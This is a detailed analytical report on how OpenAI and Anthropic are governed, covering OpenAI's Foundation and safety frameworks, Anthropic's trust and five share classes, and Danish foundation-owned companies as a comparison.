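OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough mainly by applying its Preparedness Framework, a document that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company must do about them. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but as of September 2026 the latest version dated from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It therefore did not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a company, or that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It also left out the committee's power to require safety measures or stop a model's deployment, so an employee who used it to find out who could stop a release would have got an incomplete answer.

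OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, because it had not yet specified the safeguards such a model would need. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, but the update was not ready. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI did take the problem seriously. In August it had paused many of its training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements, and it promised to revise the framework. These steps were costly, but as far as outsiders can tell, the company's managers took them, so the steps are not evidence that the Foundation was in control.

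Meanwhile, OpenAI had published a second set of rules. In May 2026 it issued the Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to satisfy a California safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework. Yet the new document is weaker than the old one in several respects:

- It does not repeat the promise to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research.
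- It says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework commits it to working with third parties on evaluations and on testing its safeguards.
- It applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers those it uses internally.

This matters for the Foundation because OpenAI's stronger promises are in the older framework. If the company abandoned one of them, it would not obviously be breaking the newer framework, adopted to satisfy the state law. The Safety and Security Committee, which can demand more than OpenAI's own rules require, would be best placed to object. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever compared the two documents.

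### How much outsiders can verify

Not For Private Gain's review examined 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements individually. The review comes from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, which are not neutral. But in November 2025 Not For Private Gain had called the final restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

The reviewers could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 commitments. These included keeping the headquarters in California, keeping the Class N stock with the nonprofit, and letting the committee require safety measures. Kolter's testimony supported the last of these. The reviewers presumed compliance with eight more because they saw no sign of a breach. Outsiders don't know, for instance, how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general or whether dual directors have attended their yearly training.

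Of the remaining seven commitments, they rated three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. They thought OpenAI had partly kept its promise to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and they could not tell whether it had set up the required committees of independent directors. The last two were not yet due: the first annual report and the appointment of a second nonprofit-only director, a seat Christiano has since filled.

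The reviewers found no proven breach, but they were working from public statements and trial transcripts, which would not reveal most kinds of breach. The attorneys general can request much more information and may already know whether there was a breach.

Some of the answers should be in OpenAI Group's annual report on its progress towards the mission. The company had not published one by September 2026. The first anniversary of the restructuring was October 28, and if a report came out around then, it attracted little attention. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the committee had used its powers, how the company had told the committee about the failures before the Hugging Face attack, and whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers.

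The campaigners also wanted to know whether OpenAI still stands by a promise in its charter, the statement of principles that the agreements require the company to follow. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Keeping this promise would probably cost investors a lot of money, so it would be a better test of the Foundation's control than any delayed release. The charter still contains the promise, but OpenAI has said very little about how it would carry it out.

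### What the directors own and run

Six of the 11 Foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six sit on OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain lists them. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, buys heavily from OpenAI for its chatbot service, Poe. Ogunlesi's investment firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, has joined a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Vélez and Vince run banks that buy OpenAI's products.

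OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, which means at least five of its nine. If only employees and managers are ruled out, Altman is the only director who isn't independent, and the company meets the requirement with eight. If all six commercial ties counted, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, and the company would not meet it. The board itself decides which ties count, so directors with such ties help to judge their own independence.

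Taylor's interest is more worrying than Vince's. BNY is so large that Vince, its chief executive, probably does not care much whether a new model comes out in March or April. Taylor's company, Sierra, sells products that depend on models like OpenAI's, so it presumably gains more when a better one arrives. It is also normal for a company to have customers on its board, and people who run large businesses tend to have relevant management experience.

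The usual remedy is recusal, where a director with a conflict stays out of the decision. This should work well enough for a contract with Helion, since the other eight directors could decide without Altman whether the price was fair. But it works badly for the decisions that matter most to the mission. If the board had to decide whether to delay a powerful model, recusing every director whose business or investments might be affected could leave three people to decide for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

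OpenAI adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024 but has not disclosed its details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what directors must declare, when they must recuse themselves, or who settles disputes about either.

### The Foundation's money

The Foundation reported interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, in a tax filing obtained by The New York Times. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into about $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to OpenAI shares. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same filing, the total makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The $26.8 billion presumably reflects the warrant that pays out if OpenAI's share price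 rises more than tenfold, which suggests that whoever valued the warrant thought such a rise had a serious chance of happening.

The Foundation's percentage of the company may have fallen since then. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of it, the Foundation's 26% would have become 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation would still appoint every director, but removing one against its wishes would take about 86% of the other stockholders' shares, down from 90%.

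OpenAI's nonprofit reported about $7.6 million in grants in its tax filing for 2024. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly 0.02% of what it held at the end of the year. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December, 凤凰网 reports, it had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

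This partly answers Not For Private Gain's complaint in September that the Foundation was moving slowly. The amount is still less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, whereas a private foundation with the same assets would have to distribute about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion. That requirement doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The Foundation also has a practical excuse for giving slowly, since nearly all its reported wealth is in shares of one company that is not yet listed. But Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If the directors believe him, it is odd to save so much of the money for later.

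The grants look reasonable. The OpenAI Foundation's three main programmes cover life sciences and curing diseases, civil society, and AI resilience, which supports technical work to reduce AI's risks. Not For Private Gain approved of these subjects and of two of the people hired to lead the programmes, Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zaremba surely knows the technology, but worthwhile research on AI's risks might sometimes embarrass OpenAI, and a co-founder may find such research harder to fund than an outsider would.

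The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that other nonprofits and foundations were raising concerns about the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability because it was so closely tied to a fast-growing company.

One test is whether the Foundation pays for things the company would otherwise have bought itself. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were also founding partners, but they appear to have contributed from their businesses. Helping workers plausibly serves OpenAI's mission, but it also earns goodwill for the company. If OpenAI Group would have paid anyway, the Foundation's charitable spending saved the Group's investors money.

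A plan that OpenAI reportedly proposed to the Trump administration in the summer of 2026 could involve much more money. Under the plan, several AI companies would each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said where its shares would come from. If it issued new ones, every stockholder would own a slightly smaller percentage of the company. If they all came from the Foundation, it would give up roughly a fifth of its holding, or about $43 billion at the March valuation, while Microsoft and the other investors would give up nothing.

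## Who do Anthropic's directors and trustees answer to?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors, not a nonprofit's subsidiary, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026. It resembles OpenAI in that a body with no owners and no financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects most of its directors. None of the current trustees is also a director, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. The trustees answer mainly to one another, and the co-founders hold most of the voting power that the trust does not.

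### The trust and its single share

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. The trust's special stock, Class T, lets it elect directors and remove those it has elected, but gives it no vote on general stockholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the trust used to hold 1,000 of these shares, which a reverse split turned into one on September 17, 2026. The share has no expiry date.

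Anthropic gave the trust control of board seats gradually, and planned for it to elect a majority of directors by 2027. In 2024 the trust elected one of five directors and was due to elect a second from that July, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, joined in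 October.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three subjects well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

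Trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. Unless the trust agreement contains further rules, a trustee who wants another year therefore needs only the votes of colleagues. The short term makes it as easy to replace a trustee who asks awkward questions as one who contributes little.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous review of the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October, reports that Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A transfer of most of the company's shares also requires advance notice. The notice presumably gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene. It is unclear whether the trustees also get notice before Anthropic releases a model, the decision they would most often need to know about.

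According to the 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum, the trustees have a duty to use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. The article says that Anthropic itself can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Stockholders are an odd choice of enforcer, because the trust exists partly to limit their influence. A stockholder could plausibly sue trustees who ignored profit. A suit against trustees who were too relaxed about safety seems less likely, though an investor who cared about safety might bring one.

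### The directors the trust has elected

In April 2026 a new appointment gave the trust's directors a majority of the board for the first time, as Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026) reports. The majority ended weeks later, when Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by October 7.

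That left six directors. The trust had elected three of them: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Stockholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the holders of preferred stock had chosen.

The vacancy mattered because, according to loops, the certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote if the board split evenly, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have settled any disagreement between the trust's directors and the rest in his own favour. There is no sign that he needed to. The trustees, whose main job is to fill board seats, could have ended this at any time by electing someone.

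The trust's directors hold some important posts. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, a Utah news site that carried a Reuters report on the prospectus. Both committee members have run or helped to run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has two specialists.

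Trustees are barred from having a financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect are not. Hastings had 9,410 shares through restricted stock, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a donor-advised fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, and that Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. These sums are probably small beside the two men's other wealth, and money in a donor-advised fund has to go to charity. Even so, the directors, who vote on whether to release a model, are not as independent of the share price as the trustees are.

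### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026 and asked its stockholders in September to approve a new voting structure. The public prospectus set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
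| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

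"General matters" include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders one. Under the new structure, the co-founders' share determines who fills all three seats, so outside investors have lost their one seat.

The seven co-founders own their share through a company called Founder LLC. Each of them, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how Founder LLC votes, so any four can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, Founder LLC generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the seven, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

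Issuing new stock does not dilute the 50.1%, because the number of votes attached to the share adjusts. The percentage also does not fall when founders give away their own shares. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% and keep their say.

The founders also vote their ordinary shares individually. After the offering, these shares gave each founder about 1.6% of Anthropic's total voting power, or roughly 11% between them. If all seven agreed, they would have about 61% of the general vote, but a founder who loses the vote inside Founder LLC is not obliged to vote ordinary shares the same way.

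Anthropic told prospective investors that buyers of Class A stock would generally be unable to affect a vote "regardless of how they vote." Investors still paid $83 a share, the price Anthropic set on November 18, which was above the planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares and the co-founders sold about 24 million of theirs, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The $83 price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

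Based on the holdings listed in the prospectus, the shares sold in the offering gave buyers roughly 6% or 7% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of its board, so it can skip some governance requirements. It uses this exemption for its nominating and corporate governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, an executive. According to Financial Express, most of the board's directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees. The exemption seems less important than it sounds, because the trust fills four board seats and the founders would decide the other three regardless of who sat on the nominating committee.

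### When the founders leave

The co-founders keep control as long as at least three of them remain eligible members of Founder LLC. If the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, then after a further 450 days Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. So the founders could keep control for about a year and a half after most of them had gone. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end their control.

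Class A stockholders would then decide general matters and elect the three remaining directors, while the trust would still elect the majority. No other single body would have comparable influence over Anthropic. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from that point, but that overstates its role, because the trust does not set strategy or manage the business.

At the same point, the board would split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. KSL notes that companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly switched to annual elections. An investor who won every available vote would still need several annual meetings to replace all the directors that stockholders elect.

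The prospectus also covers the possibility that Class T stock ends up with someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, which is some protection, but the new holder would choose the directors who interpret those provisions.

### Who can change or override the trust?

Before the listing, the main worry about the trust was that it might be unable to act against stockholders' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

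The certificate of incorporation in force in early October did not let other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary stock would have ended the trust's power over the board, but this required the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes of stock. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A separate voting agreement was also secret. The trust appeared to be a party to it, and it might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

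Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, it explains why Anthropic created Class E stock. The cover of the prospectus limits that stock to "certain limited matters" without listing them. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Those could well include disputes between the founders and the trust. Libnanews adds that Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, but does not give them.

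These accounts make the claim plausible without confirming it, and none of them gives the majority required. If a change needed 75% of the general vote, and the Class F share counted towards it, the seven founders, voting together, would have to win about a third of the votes they did not already hold. At 85%, they would need about three-fifths. If employees had to approve the change separately, the result might depend mostly on their confidence in the founders, so the trust would be weakest when the founders were most popular with staff.

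### If the trust's directors want to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, the trust's directors want three more months of testing, and the founders want to release it now. Suppose also that the trust has filled all four of its seats.

The safety and risk committee would probably raise the matter first. The full board would then vote. If the directors split according to who had elected them, the delay would pass four to three, and Dario Amodei would have to hold the model back.

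The founders could not reverse this with their 50.1%. Directors decide whether to release a product, and the founders generally cannot use their share to remove a director whom the trust elected. They would have to persuade one of the four to change sides. If one abstained instead, the vote would be tied three to three, and Amodei could break the tie in favour of release if the old rule still applies.

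If that failed, the founders could ask the trustees to replace a director. The trustees would not have to agree, and they could not order the release or the delay themselves.

The founders might next try to change the trust, with the employees' help if Mowshowitz is right. Organising such a vote would presumably take weeks or months, so it would be much more useful for preventing a repeat of the problem than for meeting a launch date. The trust's directors would know this when they first voted.

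If Amodei released the model anyway, the four directors could dismiss him as chief executive but could not remove him from the board, because the founders elect him through their shares. He and the other founders could also threaten to leave, and many researchers might follow. The directors would then be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023. So the trust's directors could probably win an argument over three months of testing, as long as the founders did not think the delay was worth a fight over control of the company.

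With the seat vacant, as it was in early October, the founders' side would have won at the first vote.

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was easier to defend then, when the trust's directors were a small minority of the board. A full board could now dismiss the chief executive by a vote of four to three without stockholder approval, and the staff could respond by threatening to leave.

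### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same points

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors? | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them, through its Class N stock | The trust elects four of seven; the co-founders' vote decides the rest |
| Who chooses the people who choose? | The Foundation's directors pick their successors | The trustees elect one another for one-year terms |
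| Do the two bodies overlap? | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards | No current trustee is a director |
| What is the controlling body's financial stake? | 26% at the restructuring, plus a warrant | None |
| Can it stop a release directly? | Yes, through its Safety and Security Committee | No; it has to act through the directors it elects |
| What must directors weigh on safety? | The mission alone | Stockholders' interests, people affected and the public benefit |
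| Who can enforce the arrangement? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic and long-standing stockholders, for the trust; stockholders with at least $2 million of shares, for the directors' duties |

Anthropic has the better answer on overlap and on money. Its trustees do not have to judge decisions that they made as directors, and a delayed release costs them nothing, whereas it could reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. (Anthropic has placed about 5% of its stock in its own Public Benefit Fund, but those are non-voting Class N shares and do not belong to the trust.)

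OpenAI's written rules on the release itself are stronger than Anthropic's, and two elected officials can enforce them. No elected official has a similar role in the arrangements between Anthropic and its trust.

### The arguments over Anthropic's structure

The best argument for the structure is that it leaves impatient investors with almost no power to do harm. Someone who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general vote and could not remove any of the trust's directors. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that this could block a merger or tender offer that other stockholders wanted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That obstacle is mostly intentional, because the company expects to turn down profitable but dangerous opportunities.

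In 2024 a commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, or they would not have invested. That criticism has largely been answered, because the two companies' Class N shares now carry almost no votes and cannot be used to abolish the trust. The companies may still have commercial influence, as Microsoft did over OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat.

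Anthropic's defenders can also say that power is divided, since four trustees, seven founders and the employees each have a role. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone controls the votes. But the seven founders have worked together for years and all left OpenAI at about the same time, so they are less likely to check one another than seven strangers would be. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but has no vote in the group.

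Unequal voting rights are at least familiar to investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The reason may only be that founders of very promising companies can demand better terms. The 19-point figure also measures returns to stockholders, who are not the people Anthropic's trust was set up to protect.

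Critics of the trust object first that its members choose one another. Anthropic could reply that any outside body with the power to choose them, whether investors, governments or staff, would bring its own interests, and that people with no stake in the company have little reason to choose badly. This is reasonable, but disinterested people can still be passive. The trustees faced no consequences for leaving a decisive seat empty for more than four months, and nobody outside the trust had the power to make them fill it sooner.

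The secrecy is harder to defend. Anthropic has described the trust as an experiment and said that some of the company's governance provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." That is a good reason to allow amendments, but not to conceal who can make them. Outsiders cannot fully verify the trust's independence until they can read the terms for overriding it. loops called for Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and thought that the offering might prompt it to do so.

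Anthropic justifies the founders' power by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They have more evidence for this than most founders would, because they left OpenAI over safety and promised to give away most of their wealth. But giving away their shares could leave them in control of a company worth over $1 trillion while owning very little of it. If they came to believe that beating a competitor was the safest course, a fall in the share price would not hurt them much, and no stockholder could outvote them. The four directors the trust appoints could still stop them, if the trustees had filled those seats with people willing to do so.

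## How do foundations that own ordinary companies govern them?

Danish foundations, which have no owners, have controlled large companies for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. These companies offer the best evidence on whether a board that answers to no stockholders can govern a big business, and by commercial standards it usually can. There is much less evidence on whether such a board would hold a company to a mission that costs money.

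### The Danish model

In the usual arrangement, which Hansmann and Thomsen describe in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018), a founder gives a foundation a controlling stake in his company towards the end of his life. He cannot take the gift back, and his descendants cannot inherit or divide the shares, according to an article published by the Carlsberg Foundation. He also writes a charter. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which is typical, requires the foundation first to secure the future of the Hempel company and then to use its profits to support science, culture and other good causes.

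The founder chooses the first foundation board, whose members usually choose their own successors. But some charters reserve a seat for one of the founder's descendants, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Danish law also lets employees elect a third of a foundation's board, though they do so at only about a fifth of foundations. The foundation votes its shares to control the company's separate board, which appoints the chief executive.

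Foundation directors have little to gain financially. The directors Hansmann and Thomsen studied earned about $13,600 a year on average, roughly a third of what directors of other listed companies received, and got no stock options. Their average age was 64, so few were trying to impress a future employer.

They also run little risk of being removed or sued. A public regulator checks that each foundation obeys the law and its own charter, but it cannot intervene in business decisions and can replace directors only for gross violations. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case, which involved a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement. So a Danish foundation's board is at least as hard to hold to account as the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has made specific promises to two attorneys general.

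Foundations that own companies are common in Denmark. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 of them, about 400 of which are economically significant. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, these foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

### Profit, risk and survival

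Danish companies owned by foundations have not done measurably worse than other companies, although standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly because nobody with money at stake is watching the managers. Between 1982 and 1992, their average return on equity (profit as a percentage of the stockholders' investment) was 11.4%, against 11.3% for family-owned companies and 10.9% for those with many small investors. From 1995 to 2002 it was 14.5%, against 12.4% and 9.1%. From 2003 to 2008 it was 11.1%, against 12.7% for listed Danish companies in general. None of these differences is statistically significant. In the last period, returns varied less among the foundation-owned companies, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points against 27.0.

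Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, looked beyond Denmark at 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020. They matched foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries. After adjusting for debt, age and other differences, they found that the foundation-owned companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Stock markets also valued these companies more highly relative to their assets, and the valuations held up better after the 2008 financial crisis. Schröder and Thomsen conclude that foundation ownership is financially competitive but do not claim that it is superior.

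Foundations are also stable owners. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies and carried less debt. Such companies also tend to survive longer, partly because a company with little debt is less likely to go bankrupt and one whose owner refuses to sell cannot disappear in a takeover.

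Foundations paid for much of this research. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the 2018 study, and the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation supported the international study. This funding is a reason for some caution, but Hansmann and Thomsen cite other researchers who reached similar results for Germany and Sweden.

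### How far apart should the two boards be?

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundation-owned companies do much better than others. They followed 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and gave each a score for the distance between the foundation's board and the business. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they had called this "managerial distance." A company got one point for each of these features:

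- no more than two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board;
- the company had private minority investors;
- it had publicly traded shares;
- the foundation owned more than one company;
- the foundation had its own address;
- the foundation's charter gave it a general charitable purpose.

Companies with no points earned an average return of 3.3% on their assets, while those with five points, the highest possible score, earned 12.6%. After adjustment for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies with higher scores were also more likely to replace their chief executive, particularly when profits were poor.

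The results for board overlap are especially relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of the foundation's board drawn from the company's directors and executives | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 75% to just under 100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

The best results came when the foundation and the company shared one or two directors, perhaps because a foundation that shares none knows too little about the business. The overlap is 82% at the OpenAI Foundation and zero at Anthropic's trust, so neither is in the most successful group. The comparison is only rough, though, because the group with no overlap contained only about eight companies.

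It is also uncertain how much of the pattern is cause and effect, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate foundation office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with data from 1998. Scores from that year predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict later scores. This supports their explanation, though one year's profit is a noisy measure. Board separation on its own was only weakly significant. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect of the score almost vanished, but the scores hardly changed, so that test could not show much either way.

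Denmark's foundation-owned banks are a more worrying example. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations, and required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Denmark dropped the requirement for overlapping boards in 2011. The banks had other weaknesses, including a long record of mediocre performance, so their failures do not prove that the overlap was at fault. But the banks are the clearest case of foundation directors failing to restrain a risky business. Both of the main studies of profitability exclude banks.

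### Good owners of what?

Founders rarely create a foundation to preserve a failing company, so foundation-owned companies may do well because they were good companies to begin with. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their study had owned their companies for an average of 44 years, and that unusually high profits normally fade much sooner. This is a fairly strong answer, but other differences, such as company culture, might still explain the results. Takeovers also distort the Danish comparison in the foundations' favour, because foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then drop out of the figures.

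A more serious limitation for an AI developer is that these studies measure commercial success. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) distinguishes between two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. The nonprofit may want the company's profits to pay for charitable work elsewhere, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does, or it may want the company itself to behave in a particular way. Carlsberg can serve its foundation's support for science by selling beer at a profit, but OpenAI would not serve its mission by selling a profitable product that is dangerous.

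A foundation that mainly wants income can also sell the company when its money would do more good elsewhere. The Wellcome Trust sold its drug company, Wellcome plc, when the company faced strong competition. A foundation that exists to guard a company's conduct would give up its main charitable work by selling.

Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved OpenAI from guarding conduct towards generating income. This describes the finances fairly, but it omits the Foundation's power to halt a model release, which would make little sense if OpenAI existed only to earn income.

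### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in late 2025 how quickly a controlling foundation can act. It controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings, an investment company it owns. Novo Nordisk had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, in August as it tried to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy, according to Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup*.

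Novo Nordisk's board then proposed to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but the Foundation wanted more extensive change. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quoted a statement from the board that the two had failed to agree and that the Foundation controlled most of the votes. The board therefore called a stockholder meeting. On November 14, 24 days after the announcement, the chair, the vice-chair and five other directors stepped down, as Novo Nordisk (2025) reported. Four directors elected by employees stayed, as did the chief executive of Novo Holdings.

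The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the Foundation and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016. Particle (2025), a news aggregator, reported that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and that CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, voted against the new directors. The Foundation had about 77% of the votes, so it could elect the directors without their support.

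OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, but their decision lasted less than a week. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in a stronger position because it announced its plan in advance, had an experienced successor ready, and replaced the board without dismissing a popular chief executive. Its directors were also trying to make the company more commercially successful, which gave employees and investors less reason to resist. A foundation that wanted to delay a profitable drug for the sake of its mission might have found it much harder to replace the board.

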